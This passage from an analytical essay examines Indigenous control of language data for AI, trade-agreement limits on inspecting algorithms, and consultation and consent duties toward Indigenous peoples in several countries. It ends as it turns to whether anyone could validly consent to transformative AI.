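If peoples withhold their recordings, general-purpose models may work poorly for them. In OpenAI's tests, Whisper's error rate roughly halved with every 16-fold increase in the amount of transcribed training audio in a language. One large version got about 39 percent of words wrong in Māori, compared with about 4 percent in English. A Māori speaker whose phone makes that many mistakes will probably switch to English, which would hinder efforts to revive the language.

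Missing data can also cause physical harm. Pursuit's *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* describes an Australian eye-screening tool that was trained only on data from Chinese clinics and produced many false positives for Aboriginal patients. Although nobody took their people's data, these patients could still be wrongly sent for treatment, which better data might have prevented.

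*It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) describes a continuing tension for Indigenous communities between keeping control of language data and using technology that could help revive a language. It draws on interviews with 17 researchers who work in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. All 17 emphasised that a project must start from a community's need. Most were not Indigenous, however, so the interviews are weak evidence of what the communities themselves would choose.

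Te Hiku's results are the best evidence against the argument for scraping. The error rate of its Māori model fell from 27 percent in the first version to 10 percent. Its current model, which also handles New Zealand English, has 120 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the largest Whisper model. These error rates come from Te Hiku's own test, which uses 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. The Māori part of FLEURS, the public test on which OpenAI measured Whisper, has only four speakers, and Duncan and colleagues judge two of them to have poor pronunciation. The translator of its sentences also described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy.

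As Te Hiku's model got better at the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS, possibly because FLEURS lacks speech of that kind. On Te Hiku's own test, the model also got slightly worse at contemporary first-language speech and bilingual speech, which Te Hiku accepted because its community's priority is to restore the sound of native speakers. A company serving 100 languages would have little reason to make the same choice, and this may be a better argument for community control than the error rates. Outsiders can't repeat Te Hiku's measurements, though, because it keeps its test private to protect the community's sovereignty over its language. The test also favours the dialect of the far north.

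A newer Māori project needed far less data. Keegan and Eng built a synthetic voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, though developers often want hundreds, according to Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026). The recordings came from a Māori language expert in the Waikato-Maniapoto region. The voice had an error rate of 6.78 percent, which is good by current standards. A professional evaluator rated its naturalness and pronunciation during development, and 68 fluent speakers listened to both human and synthetic audio. The team tuned the voice to what Keegan calls the "Māori ear" and intended it as a template for other tribes to adapt to their own dialects, according to the Waikato Herald.

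The voice can run offline on an ordinary local computer, so its users do not have to send anything to a foreign company. But if the team lets the public download it, someone could copy the voice and make it say things that its speaker never would. Any developer that releases weights has the same problem.

Azin and colleagues worked with Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic to develop nine categories for a system that finds Indigenous knowledge in published research. They began at a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay, and ran language software over 417 public documents. An expert reviewed a fifth of the names and terms that one tool had picked out and accepted about 95 percent. Another tool looked for relevant passages, and reviewers found 78 percent of a sample of 105 useful to communities but only 65 percent correctly categorised. The reviewers were researchers who work closely with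 Indigenous communities, and the communities' own review is still to come. The partners helped decide what the system should look for, but the project used models that others had already trained.

A community that wants its own chatbot would depend on outsiders even more. A speech model can work well with a few hundred hours of audio, but a language model needs an enormous amount of text. A University of Waikato report on a possible Māori language model discusses ways to adapt an existing model by training a small number of additional weights. This is affordable, but the community would control only the additions. The underlying model would still come from a company that probably scraped the web, perhaps including the community's own stories.

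Money is another limit. New Zealand's government agreed to fund Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, and the Māori language has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers. A people with 300 speakers and no such grant can't easily copy Te Hiku. Some researchers interviewed by Cooper and colleagues suggest building a tool with one community and then letting others adapt its software, which would spread the cost without pooling anyone's recordings. Each people would still have to record and transcribe its own speakers, and some languages have very few left.

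## Consultation duties in other countries

Te Hiku can refuse to share its archive, but only New Zealand's government can require a foreign company to open its software to inspection. The government gave up part of that power in 2018, when it signed a Pacific trade agreement. In 2021, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the government had breached its obligations to Māori by accepting the agreement's terms on software without understanding how they would affect Māori. The finding was not binding, but few if any rulings on Indigenous rights bear more directly on the rules for AI.

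New Zealand, the United States, Norway, Australia and the Philippines have built their duties quite differently:

| Country | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Does a refusal bind? | Will a court enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Zealand | The government | Decisions that significantly affect Māori interests | No | Mainly where a statute mentions the Treaty of Waitangi |
| United States | Federal agencies | Policies with substantial direct effects on tribes; federal projects that may affect historic places | No | Only duties in a statute, treaty or regulation |
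| Norway | State, county and municipal authorities | Laws and measures that may directly affect Sámi interests | No | Yes, and a treaty also protects Sámi culture itself |
| Australia | The government granting a right, and the company receiving it | Mining grants and some compulsory purchases on native title land | No, a tribunal can decide instead | Yes |
| Philippines | Agencies that issue permits, and the applicant | Projects and licences in an ancestral domain | Yes | Yes |

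### New Zealand's Treaty

Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. Its Māori and English texts differ on how much authority the chiefs gave up, so judges and governments tend to rely on the Treaty's principles. The main ones are partnership (dealing with Māori in good faith) and active protection (taking positive steps to safeguard their interests). In 1987 New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered an unlimited duty to consult unworkable. But it held that the government must know enough to act consistently with the Treaty, which often requires consulting Māori.

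Courts can normally enforce the Treaty principles against ministers only where a statute mentions them. The Tribunal, which Parliament set up in 1975, can examine almost any government policy, but it can only make recommendations, except in a few kinds of land claim. In August 2026 ministers rejected its call to halt a review of the Treaty clauses in legislation, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review* (2026). David Seymour, leader of a governing party, complained that the Tribunal's members "seem to think of themselves as some sort of alternative government". Removing the clauses would do more lasting damage to Māori claims than ignoring the Tribunal, because courts usually can't enforce the principles without them.

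### How trade terms limit control of algorithms

The agreement is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which now has twelve members. Separate articles of its e-commerce chapter require members to let businesses send data abroad and forbid members to require that a business keep its computers in the country. Members also may not demand access to the source code (the written instructions that make up a program) of foreign mass-market software as a condition of its sale or use.

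Suppose that in 2030, after complaints from Māori borrowers, New Zealand's Parliament bans the sale of credit-scoring software until an auditor and a Māori body have read the code and checked it for bias. A Japanese developer could object, and Japan could bring a dispute. If Parliament also required companies to keep recordings of Māori speech on servers in New Zealand, that requirement would be subject to the two articles on data.

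The chapter restricts governments less than this may suggest. It does not cover government purchasing or information that a government holds, so a ministry buying a child-welfare risk score could include a right of inspection in the contract. It is also doubtful whether "source code" includes a model's weights, which determine most of what an AI system does. An auditor can learn a lot by testing a model without reading its code or weights. The articles on data allow restrictions that serve a legitimate public policy if they go no further than necessary, and a separate exception lets New Zealand treat Māori more favourably.

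But a government can rely on an exception only if it is willing to risk a dispute. Trade lawyers call it "regulatory chill" when officials drop a measure, or never draft it, because they fear losing. This is hard to prove because laws that were never written can't be produced as evidence.

### What the Tribunal found

The case began as a wider challenge to the trade agreement. According to the Waitangi Tribunal (2021), mediation settled the complaints about secrecy and about how the government had dealt with Māori, and most claimants withdrew. The Tribunal heard the two remaining claims, both about data sovereignty, over three days in November 2020.

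The Waitangi Tribunal found that the government had breached the principles of partnership and active protection. MFAT's *Wai 2522 E-commerce Report* (2022), a briefing from the foreign affairs and trade ministry to its minister, summarises the reasoning. Officials had not understood which Māori interests the e-commerce chapter might affect, so they had not negotiated protection for them. The interest at stake was *mātauranga Māori*, the body of Māori knowledge and culture. The Tribunal considered the combined risks from the articles on data flows, server location and source code significant, and found that relying on exceptions did not amount to active protection. It found no breach in a fourth article, which forbids discrimination against foreign digital products.

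The point about exceptions is the most useful for AI. To use the public policy exception, a government has to persuade a trade panel that its measure is no stricter than necessary, which requires weighing the measure against trade. The Tribunal held that *mātauranga Māori* is not "readily amenable to some form of balancing exercise" with trade objectives. If that is right, an exception that depends on balancing cannot properly protect *mātauranga Māori*.

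The Tribunal accepted that nobody could say how large the risk was. A Canadian court would probably have dismissed the claim for that reason. In 2015 the Federal Court of Appeal held that Canada did not have to consult the Hupacasath First Nation before ratifying an investment treaty with China, because any effect on the nation's rights was speculative. Claimants have less to prove under the principle of active protection because it concerns what a government did to guard against a risk. A body that can only make recommendations may also find it easier to set a low threshold.

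The Tribunal found a breach but made no recommendations, an approach it called "perhaps novel". It reasoned that New Zealand had little chance of changing the agreement quickly and that the government was already dealing with Māori much better. The ministry had begun to fund Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, a body the claimants set up under the mediation agreement to engage with trade policy. Officials then proposed to answer the claimants in writing, make no public announcement and report to ministers in 18 months.

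MFAT credits the finding with changes to the digital trade chapter of New Zealand's agreement with the European Union. This is the ministry's account of its own conduct, though it also reports that Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, the claimants' body, acknowledged the new text while remaining strongly critical of the agreement as a whole. The CPTPP articles did not change. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga's *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade* argues that those articles restrict the future adoption of Māori systems for governing data.

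### Adding AI to the agreement

CPTPP members are now renegotiating the chapter. The CPTPP Commission's *Joint Ministerial Statement on the occasion of the Ninth Commission Meeting* (2025) commits them to talks on new AI provisions and upgraded rules on data flows. The talks were due to begin early in 2026, and Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) reported the launch of the upgrade negotiations on 28 November.

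New Zealand consulted Māori about what to seek in the review of the trade agreement. MFAT's *The 2024-2025 General Review of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement* (2026) lists Ngā Toki Whakarururanga and Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu, the council of a large South Island tribe, among those who responded. Officials aimed for more explicit protection of Māori trade interests in the e-commerce chapter. They also led discussions with Canada on a possible chapter on Indigenous trade, but the members did not reach the necessary consensus. The members agreed to negotiate on women's economic empowerment, possibly in a new chapter. Their list of e-commerce topics includes online safety and electronic payments but nothing specific to Indigenous peoples.

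Some of those consulted wanted Indigenous peoples to have an independent seat beside the governments. Without one, New Zealand can adopt the Māori position in full and still fail to persuade eleven other governments. An AI clause will need the consensus that the Indigenous chapter lacked, so New Zealand can more easily block a bad clause than obtain a good one. A Māori body could reasonably ask ministers to promise in advance to reject any rules on algorithms that lack the protection missing from the 2018 text.

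The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* argues that, at a minimum, Māori must have meaningful influence over how AI systems are governed and used. This is advice, so unless a statute requires compliance, a ministry that ignored it would mostly risk another finding from the Waitangi Tribunal.

### The United States

President Clinton's Executive Order 13175, issued in 2000, requires US federal agencies to seek "meaningful and timely input" from tribal officials on policies with substantial direct effects on tribes. It covers regulations and proposed legislation, so its formal scope is broader than that of Canadian law after *Mikisew Cree*. But tribes cannot enforce it in court, and it only encourages independent regulators to comply.

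The federal government also has a trust responsibility, a duty to look after tribal lands and interests somewhat as a trustee would. Courts enforce it only where the government has accepted a specific duty in a treaty, statute or regulation. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the treaty establishing the Navajo reservation did not require the government to take active steps to secure water for it. The trust responsibility alone is therefore little help to a tribe that fears a data centre will drain its river.

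Consultation duties set by statute are much stronger. The US National Historic Preservation Act requires federal agencies to consult tribes about places of religious or cultural importance to them, and courts enforce this duty. In 2010 a federal judge in California halted a large solar project because the Interior Department had not properly consulted the Quechan Tribe. The department had sent many letters and held public meetings, but the judge did not accept these as consultation with a government. The Tonawanda Seneca could not use the Act against a county agency, because the duty applies only to federal agencies.

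In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. Tribes used places on much of that land long before it became federal. There seems to be no published evidence that the White House consulted tribes before he signed, and the duty to consult in Executive Order 13175 binds agencies, not the president. The agencies that choose sites and issue permits still have to consult tribes, but by then the policy of building on federal land is settled, and tribes can argue only about where to build.

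### Australia

Australia's constitution imposes no duty to consult. In 2023 voters rejected an amendment that would have created an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander body to advise Parliament and the government. The body could have commented on AI bills.

Australia's *Native Title Act 1993* gives a narrower right to negotiate. Native title means rights to land that come from a people's own laws and customs. Before a government grants a mining lease on land where native title is held or claimed, the government and the mining company must negotiate in good faith with the title holders or registered claimants. If they haven't reached agreement after six months, any party can ask the National Native Title Tribunal to decide. The Gomeroi people of New South Wales voted overwhelmingly against a gas project on their land, but in May 2025 the tribunal ruled that the government could grant the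 leases.

The deadline gives both sides a reason to negotiate, but it favours a company that can wait. The right also depends heavily on the kind of land. Private freehold ownership normally extinguishes native title, so a company building a data centre on an industrial estate in Sydney will not have to negotiate under the Act.

Training data is even further from its terms. In October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exception that would have let AI developers mine Australian works without permission. Aboriginal musicians had campaigned against the exception, but that does not amount to consultation, and there seems to be no published evidence that ministers separately consulted Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. Many of them wanted this result, though it helps them less where someone else owns the copyright.

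### The Philippines

The Philippines is the only one of the five whose general law on Indigenous rights makes consent a condition of a project. Under the *Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act* of 1997, no agency may license a mine, a dam or a similar project in an ancestral domain until the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples certifies that the community has consented. The Act defines consent as the consensus of all members, reached under their own customary law. A community can stop a project that skipped the process. In 2000 the Supreme Court divided seven to seven on whether the Act was constitutional, which left it in force.

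A right this strong puts great pressure on whoever certifies it. The president appoints the commissioners. A developer that cannot win over a community may look for more agreeable people to speak for the community, and how often that happens matters more to the community than the wording of the Act.

The commission's rules also require consent for research that documents Indigenous knowledge, so a linguist who wants to record elders for a speech model should need the community's agreement. This requirement is unusually close to a consent rule for training data, but it would be hard to apply to a foreign company that copied the same recordings from the web.

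Indigenous peoples in the Philippines have less power to refuse national policies than projects on their land. In late November 2026 the CPTPP's members agreed to open accession talks with the Philippines, which would have to accept the agreement's rules on data and source code and probably whatever the members decide about AI. There seems to be no published evidence that the government consulted Indigenous peoples about applying. The Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act gives them a general right to take part in decisions that may affect them, but its consent requirement applies to activities in an ancestral domain, such as building a dam. They therefore cannot use it to block a trade agreement that limits how the state may regulate algorithms.

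### Norway and the Fosen windfarms

Norway was the first country to ratify ILO Convention 169. Since 2021 its *Sámi Act* has required state, county and municipal authorities to consult the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, about laws and other measures that may affect them directly. The authorities must aim for agreement but can proceed without it. Determining who represents the Indigenous people is easier in Norway than in most countries because the Sámi elect their own parliament, although reindeer herders also have separate rights.

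In June 2025 Norway's government published a draft law to implement the European Union's AI Act and invited public comments until the end of September. There seems to be no published evidence of a separate consultation with the Sámi Parliament. The ministry could argue that it didn't need one, since Norway's earlier consultation procedures, much like Colombia's rule, excluded general matters that affect all of society. That argument would be far weaker for a state project to train a model on Sámi speech.

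Norway's best-known case shows that a court may be able to do little once a project has been built. In 2010 the energy regulator licensed windfarms on the Fosen peninsula, where two groups of Sámi families are allowed to keep up to 2,100 reindeer. The families appealed, and in 2013 the energy ministry upheld the licences with some changes, assuming that the site at Storheia would not "be lost as winter pasture". According to the timeline in the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021), the developer then built under a decision that let it take the land before the courts had settled compensation. In 2018 a UN committee asked Norway to suspend work at Storheia, but construction continued. By 2020 the disputed windfarms at Storheia and Roan had 151 turbines.

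That June, an appeal court found that the ministry's assumption was mostly wrong. Storheia and the eastern part of Roan were in practice lost as late winter pasture, which threatened the existence of herding on Fosen. But the court thought the herders could feed their animals through the winter instead, and awarded each group about 44.6 million kroner, largely to pay for winter feeding.

In October 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously declared the licences invalid. JURIST's *Norway Supreme Court rules for Sámi reindeer herders in wind power case* (2021) explains that the ruling rested on Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects minorities' right to enjoy their culture. The judges rejected winter feeding as an adequate remedy. They also thought the need for green energy could not justify the harm, because the state could have chosen less damaging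 sites. The Covenant had been part of Norwegian law since 1999, but Ravna's *The Fosen Case and the Protection of Sámi Culture in Norway* (2022) observes that it had mattered more in politics than in the courts. According to the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment*, this was the first time that Sámi affected by a development project in their traditional areas had won in the Supreme Court by relying on human rights.

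Article 27 goes further than the Canadian duty to consult, which mostly concerns process. The effect on the herders was decisive, so even perfect consultation could not have made a windfarm lawful if it destroyed their way of life.

The Norwegian judges ruled the wind farms' licences invalid but did not order anyone to remove the turbines, which kept running. The herders' lawyers thought the turbines might have to come down, according to The Guardian's *Norway court rules two windfarms harming Sami reindeer herders* (2021). The case had reached the court through proceedings on compensation, and the ruling ended those proceedings, so the herders won on their rights but lost the award of 44.6 million kroner. The government spent more than a year studying what to do. Protesters, many of them young Sámi, occupied the energy ministry in February 2023, and in March the prime minister apologised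 for the violation of the herders' rights.

The southern group settled in December 2023. The developer agreed to pay it about 7 million kroner a year while the windfarm operates, the state promised extra winter pasture elsewhere, and the herders gained a veto over running the turbines beyond the current licence period. Over 20 years, these payments would total about 140 million kroner before discounting, roughly three times the award the group had lost. The northern group settled in March 2024. The judgment had greatly strengthened the herders' bargaining position, but the land already had roads and turbines on it.

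A government that loses a case over an AI system already in use would have the same reasons to keep it running. If a model handled a million benefit payments a month, ministers would argue that switching it off would hurt recipients, and a court might well give them time to repair it, as Justice Ross did with British Columbia's mineral registry. A court could do much less about a model that others had already downloaded than about the turbines at Fosen, which Norway could still take down.

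## What consultation has changed in practice

The Fosen herders' victory in court eventually brought them money, extra pasture and a say over the windfarm's future, but the turbines are still there. Formal consultations on mines and wells in Latin America have had similar results. The projects have almost always gone ahead, and any gain for local people was usually money.

Consultation can stop a project, change its terms or give a people a share of its benefits, but a process that does one of these may fail at the others. In *Participation on the Edge*, Zaremberg and Torres Wong compared mining, oil and gas projects in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico, with and without consultation. They looked at whether communities prevented extraction, whether they shared in the profits and whether state repression fell. In many cases, these three outcomes did not occur together.

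### No refusals in three countries

Torres Wong (2019), in *El peligroso nexo entre la industria extractiva, los territorios indígenas*, reports that every consultation on an extractive project in those three countries ended in approval. She draws on her own book, which is based on two years of research combining fieldwork in communities with statistical analysis. The approvals include dozens of mining and oil projects, some in the Amazon.

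The number of refusals therefore seems to be zero, but the total number of consultations is harder to establish. *Endogenous Participation* (Falleti and Riofrancos) lists 58 oil and gas consultations that Bolivia's hydrocarbons ministry led between 2007 and 2017, but does not give their outcomes. *A diez años del «Baguazo»* (Morel 2019), a review of Torres Wong's book, reports that Mexico had held only two consultations by 2016. The Bolivian record is the most surprising, because a 2005 law required the government to respect whatever a consultation decided. The government narrowed the right to consultation in 2015.

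Communities kept extraction out of Chetilla in Peru, Challapata in Bolivia and Capulálpam de Méndez in Mexico without holding an official consultation. All three had strong local organisations that made decisions collectively, and Torres Wong thinks this explains their success better than the government's ideology or the scope of the law does. Three cases are a small sample, though, and a local organisation may be strong partly because the community has another way to make a living, such as ecotourism in Capulálpam.

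Governments also choose where to consult, and Morel notes that they prefer places where they expect they can negotiate. Suppose officials want to approve 100 projects, and local people would refuse 20 of them. If officials consult only on the other 80, the refusal rate among consultations is zero.

Officials can avoid consultation by defining Indigenous land or a project's effects narrowly, as Jaskoski shows in *Environmental Violence Engaged* with one case each from Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. In 2014 Colombia approved 100 more oil wells in Putumayo, although it had agreed with nearby communities in 2006 on a limit of 39. The interior ministry had decided that no Indigenous people were present in the project area. The Nasa people went to the Constitutional Court, which in 2016 ordered consultation and compensation but let oil production continue. Jaskoski picked her cases from prominent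 conflicts, so they are good evidence of how officials avoid consultation but not of how often.

In Peru, a people that wants no mine at all may do better outside the official consultation process than in it. Some of the country's clearest refusals came from votes that communities organised themselves. In Tambogrande in 2002, 78 percent of voters took part and 98 percent of them rejected a Canadian company's mine (Schilling-Vacaflor and Flemmer, *Conflict Transformation through Prior Consultation?*, 2015). The central government did not accept the result, but the company left. *From the implementation gap to Indigenous empowerment* (Wright and Tomaselli, 2019) reports that boycotting consultations has also become a successful way to stop projects, even though Peru's Constitutional Court treats consultation as an obligation for Indigenous peoples as well as for the state.

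### Bargaining or empty procedure

One would expect a refusal rate of zero if consultation worked very well, but also if it didn't work at all. When it works well, a company hears objections early, moves its wells, improves its offer, and drops any project that no offer could make acceptable, so only projects with local support reach the final meeting. When it doesn't work, officials arrive with the contract already signed and collect signatures.

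There is evidence for each reading. Torres Wong found that many Indigenous groups come to a consultation intending to negotiate, which is unsurprising where the land is poor and there are few other ways to earn money. But she adds that the agencies leave very little room for participation and that the groups do not see rejection as an option. It is therefore impossible to tell from their agreement alone whether they wanted the mine.

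Flemmer and Schilling‐Vacaflor (2016), in *Unfulfilled promises of the consultation approach*, lean towards the second reading. They studied the first state-led consultations on oil and gas in Bolivia and Peru, from 2007 to 2014. Indigenous groups did not control the process, had difficulty defending or even expressing their own demands, and obtained limited or very general results.

Official Peruvian figures are not enough to establish what consultation has changed in practice. The foreword to the World Bank's *La Consulta Previa en el Perú* mentions 23 processes, all of which ended in agreements it describes as good for both sides. By 2017 the total had risen to 42, of which 34 were complete, according to CAAAP (2017), a Peruvian organisation that works with Amazonian peoples. Sanborn and Paredes found that by January 2015 the government had held no consultations on mining decisions, though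 minerals are among the country's main exports. In September 2025 the Ministerio de Cultura (2025) listed 14 completed consultations, six of which concerned mining. These 14 were evidently a batch and not the running total.

These are counts of completed consultations. Agreements reached in a consultation bind both sides, according to a research note from Peru's Congreso de la República, but an agreement can cover moving an access road without anyone having discussed whether to dig the mine. A count of completed consultations would also presumably include the one on Lot 192, an Amazonian oil block, which CAAAP considers a failure in several respects because it broke basic principles of ILO Convention 169.

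Better data would distinguish the two readings:

| What to examine | If the people bargained successfully | If the procedure was empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans before and after | Site, size or timing changed at the people's request | The plans barely changed |
| Projects that never reached a decision | Developers withdrew some after talks | Developers withdrew none |
| Projects without any consultation | Few, and not especially unpopular | Many, including the most unpopular |
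| Payments | Higher where the harm or profit is greater | Small, whatever the project |
| Promises five years later | Mostly kept, with someone checking | Forgotten or impossible to check |
| Members' own accounts | They thought they could refuse | They thought refusal was pointless |

Alva-Arévalo's *De la teoría a la práctica* examines the official minutes of Peru's oil and gas consultations to judge whether the state followed international rules or just informed people of its plans. Minutes can show who asked for what and who got an answer, but researchers need interviews to learn what people were afraid to say in front of officials. Projects that companies quietly drop are the hardest to study because the companies rarely publish their reasons.

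### Payments and changed terms

There is much better evidence that consultation has led to shared benefits than that it has stopped projects, though the benefits were very uneven. In the cases Morel describes, the Achuar and Quechua of Andoas in Peru, the Guaraní of the Bolivian Chaco and the Yaqui of northern Mexico had enough local influence to win good economic terms. The Mosetén in Bolivia and the Kukama Kukamiria and Capanahua in Peru were politically weaker and could not negotiate with the state as equals. In Bolivia's gas fields, most payments to Indigenous groups ranged from about $50,000 to $2 million, but the Guaraní organisation of Itika Guasu got considerably more. None of the consultations put environmental protection first.

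In Canada, companies usually settle such terms in a private contract called an impact and benefit agreement. It may cover jobs, training, contracts for local businesses, environmental monitoring and payments. Under the Raglan agreement of 1995, for example, Inuit in northern Quebec receive 4.5 percent of a nickel mine's profits once the owner has recovered its initial investment. They would receive $9 million in a year with $200 million of profit and nothing in a year with a loss. A fixed annual payment is safer for a small community, but it wouldn't rise if the price of nickel doubled.

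Many of these contracts are confidential, so a people negotiating its first one can't easily find out what its neighbours got, while the company may have signed a dozen and knows their terms. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh managed to get access to such agreements in Australia, and in 2008 he published a comparison of about 40 between mining companies and Aboriginal groups. Their protection of cultural sites varied from strong to very weak, and he concluded that negotiation protects heritage only where something makes up for the Aboriginal side's weak bargaining position. This fits what Torres Wong found in Latin America, although the laws are quite different.

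Costa Rica is a rare case of consultation shaping a general rule. According to Wright and Tomaselli, the government spent 24 months consulting on how it should consult in future, and 22 of the country's 24 Indigenous peoples consented to the resulting mechanism. This is a more useful precedent for AI legislation than consultations over oil wells, because it concerned rules rather than a particular place. But the procedure would benefit the peoples asked to approve it, and no investor was waiting for their decision.

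In the United States, tribes often doubt that their advice changes anything. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed consultation on infrastructure such as pipelines. It interviewed officials from 57 tribes and 21 agencies and read comments that 100 tribes had sent to the government in 2016. Tribes complained that agencies started consulting too late and gave their views too little weight, while agencies said they had trouble reaching the right tribal officials and too few staff. Unhappy tribes were probably more likely to send comments, and the auditors did not trace what happened to individual projects. They mainly recommended that agencies state in their policies how they will tell tribes what became of their input.

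### Counting lawsuits in Canada

Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of consultation lawsuits across Canada, or of how many succeed. Bill Gallagher, a lawyer who tracks natural resource disputes, had counted more than 150 legal wins for Indigenous groups by 2012. His list covers more than the duty to consult, and it leaves out losses, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Even a complete count of court rulings could mislead, because the cases that reach a judge are not typical. The clearest cases tend to settle, since a government that knows it will lose has good reason to negotiate. Winning also usually leads only to a new round of consultation, so a better statistic would record what had happened to each project five years after the judgment, and whether its terms had changed.

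Lawsuits also matter because delay is expensive for developers, and disputes outside court can be costly too. A study by First Peoples Worldwide, an advocacy organisation, found that the Dakota Access oil pipeline's owner and its banks lost billions of dollars after failing to get the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's consent, Native News Online reported in 2023. Such losses may make other developers more careful, but the pipeline was still built without the tribe's consent.

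Delay hurts First Nations as well. Chief Billy-Joe Tuccaro of the Mikisew Cree told a Senate committee in June 2026 that his nation had won a Supreme Court case on consultation in 2005 and that the duty had still "not been realized". According to the Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples' *Evidence* (2026), the nation challenged Alberta's whole consultation system in 2020, and in 2026 it sued Alberta and Canada over the cumulative effects of development. This is one side's testimony, but the nation's return to court two decades after its win is a good reason not to equate legal victories with results.

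### Staff, deadlines and expert advice

A First Nation with a few hundred members may have one or two people to answer every letter about logging, roads, water and mines. If two employees each work 1,600 hours a year and receive 400 requests between them, they have eight hours for each request, including time to read the file, ask the elders and visit the site. A serious study of one large project would use up the time for dozens of others.

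Officials and companies handle each project as a separate task, but people who live above a gas field are consulted on all of them, so the burden accumulates. In the Bolivian list, for example, Itika Guasu appears in eight of the 58 consultations, and three of those eight began in 2014. Another consultation that year, on a seismic survey, involved 68 peasant communities as well as two Indigenous territories.

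Short deadlines add to the difficulty of responding to a proposal. Sturgeon Lake had 15 working days to respond to the Wonder Valley plans, and Tuccaro told the senators that a new Alberta law lets a minister guarantee some projects an approval within 120 days. He called this a "rigged process". Some deadline is reasonable because a developer can't wait forever, but 120 days is too short to observe a river through both a summer and a winter. It would be fairer to start counting the days only when the Indigenous people being consulted has the complete file and the money to study it.

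Tuccaro proposed requiring the Crown and developers to pay for First Nations' work in proportion to the project's cost. The principle seems right, because the developer creates the work and profits from the result. But cost is an imperfect measure, since a cheap culvert can ruin a spawning stream and cheap software can affect every family on a reserve. People may also suspect that an expert paid by a developer works for the developer. Developers could instead pay into an independent fund that the nation uses to hire its own hydrologist or programmer, which would remove most of that suspicion.

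Justin Roy, a councillor of the Kebaowek First Nation, told the same committee that consultation had too often become "more about process than relationship". More money alone would not fix this. It might pay for more meetings of the kind he objects to, unless officials hold them while some decisions are still open.

AI could help or hurt consultation. A language model can summarise a 4,000-page application overnight, which might have helped in Clyde River. It can also help a company write such an application, and a ministry that drafts notices automatically could send ten times as many. The nation's staff would still have to check the summary and talk to the people whose land is at stake, and AI would not make either task much faster.

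### A nuclear waste site that needed two agreements

Canada's search for a place to bury its used nuclear fuel gave local people more power than any of the processes above. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, a non-profit that the nuclear power producers set up under a 2002 federal law, promised to build only where it had informed and willing hosts. In 2010 it invited communities to volunteer. Twenty-two areas entered the process, and the organization paid for local studies and independent advice. A community could learn about the project for years without committing to it, and could leave.

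By 2020 two areas in Ontario remained, one near the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation in the north-west, and the other in South Bruce, near Lake Huron, in the territory of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. Each community chose its own way of deciding. In Ignace, 77 percent of participants in a 2024 poll were in favour, and the council agreed in July. Wabigoon Lake's members voted in November to go forward. The organisation chose their area on 28 November 2024, more than 14 years after the search began. About 51 percent of voters in South Bruce had also been in favour, but the Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not decided.

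In an earlier case, an Indigenous nation's refusal stopped a project. Ontario Power Generation, the province's electricity company, wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste near Lake Huron and had promised not to build without the Saugeen Ojibway Nation's support. In January 2020 the nation's members voted against the plan by 1,058 to 170, and the company dropped it after some 15 years of work.

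Wabigoon Lake agreed only to further study of the site. The nation did not approve the repository, which still has to pass a federal review and an assessment by the nation under its own laws. Consent in stages makes sense when much of the relevant information, such as how water moves through the deep rock, becomes available only after years of drilling.

Ignace's agreement is worth about $170 million over the life of the project, or about $140,000 for each of its roughly 1,200 residents. For that sum, a struggling town might accept a risk that a rich one would refuse. But it would be odd to ask a town to take the whole country's waste without payment.

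The most serious objection concerns who counted as a host. Eagle Lake First Nation says the site is also in its traditional territory. In December 2024 it went to the Federal Court, arguing that the organisation had wrongly rejected it as a host and so denied it the right to consent. Ignace had a say, although the site is about 40 kilometres away and outside the town's boundaries. Other First Nations fear harm to rivers downstream, and trucks or trains will carry the fuel past many towns that never voted. If a developer chooses the hosts, it keeps great power over the outcome even when it promises to respect every host's refusal.

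The process suggests that, for other long-lived risks, a developer can honour a refusal when it has time to wait and an alternative to turn to. Canada's used fuel was already in storage at the power stations, so another five years of talks cost money but caused no emergency. The organisation also had a second site until the last months. A company that expects a rival to overtake it within a year has neither advantage. The fuel will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, so nearly everyone who will live with the decision could not have voted in the Ignace poll, however it was designed.

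## Whether anyone could validly consent to transformative AI

If Wabigoon Lake had refused Canada's nuclear waste, the waste would have stayed out of its territory, but a people that refused transformative AI would probably have to live with its effects anyway, because somebody else could build it. That makes it hard to call their consent free, and the other conditions of free, prior and informed consent are hard to meet too. No duty to consult requires a company to ask the public before it builds such a system, but many scientists and campaigners now think somebody should ask the public first.

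### Public buy-in, elections and individual consent

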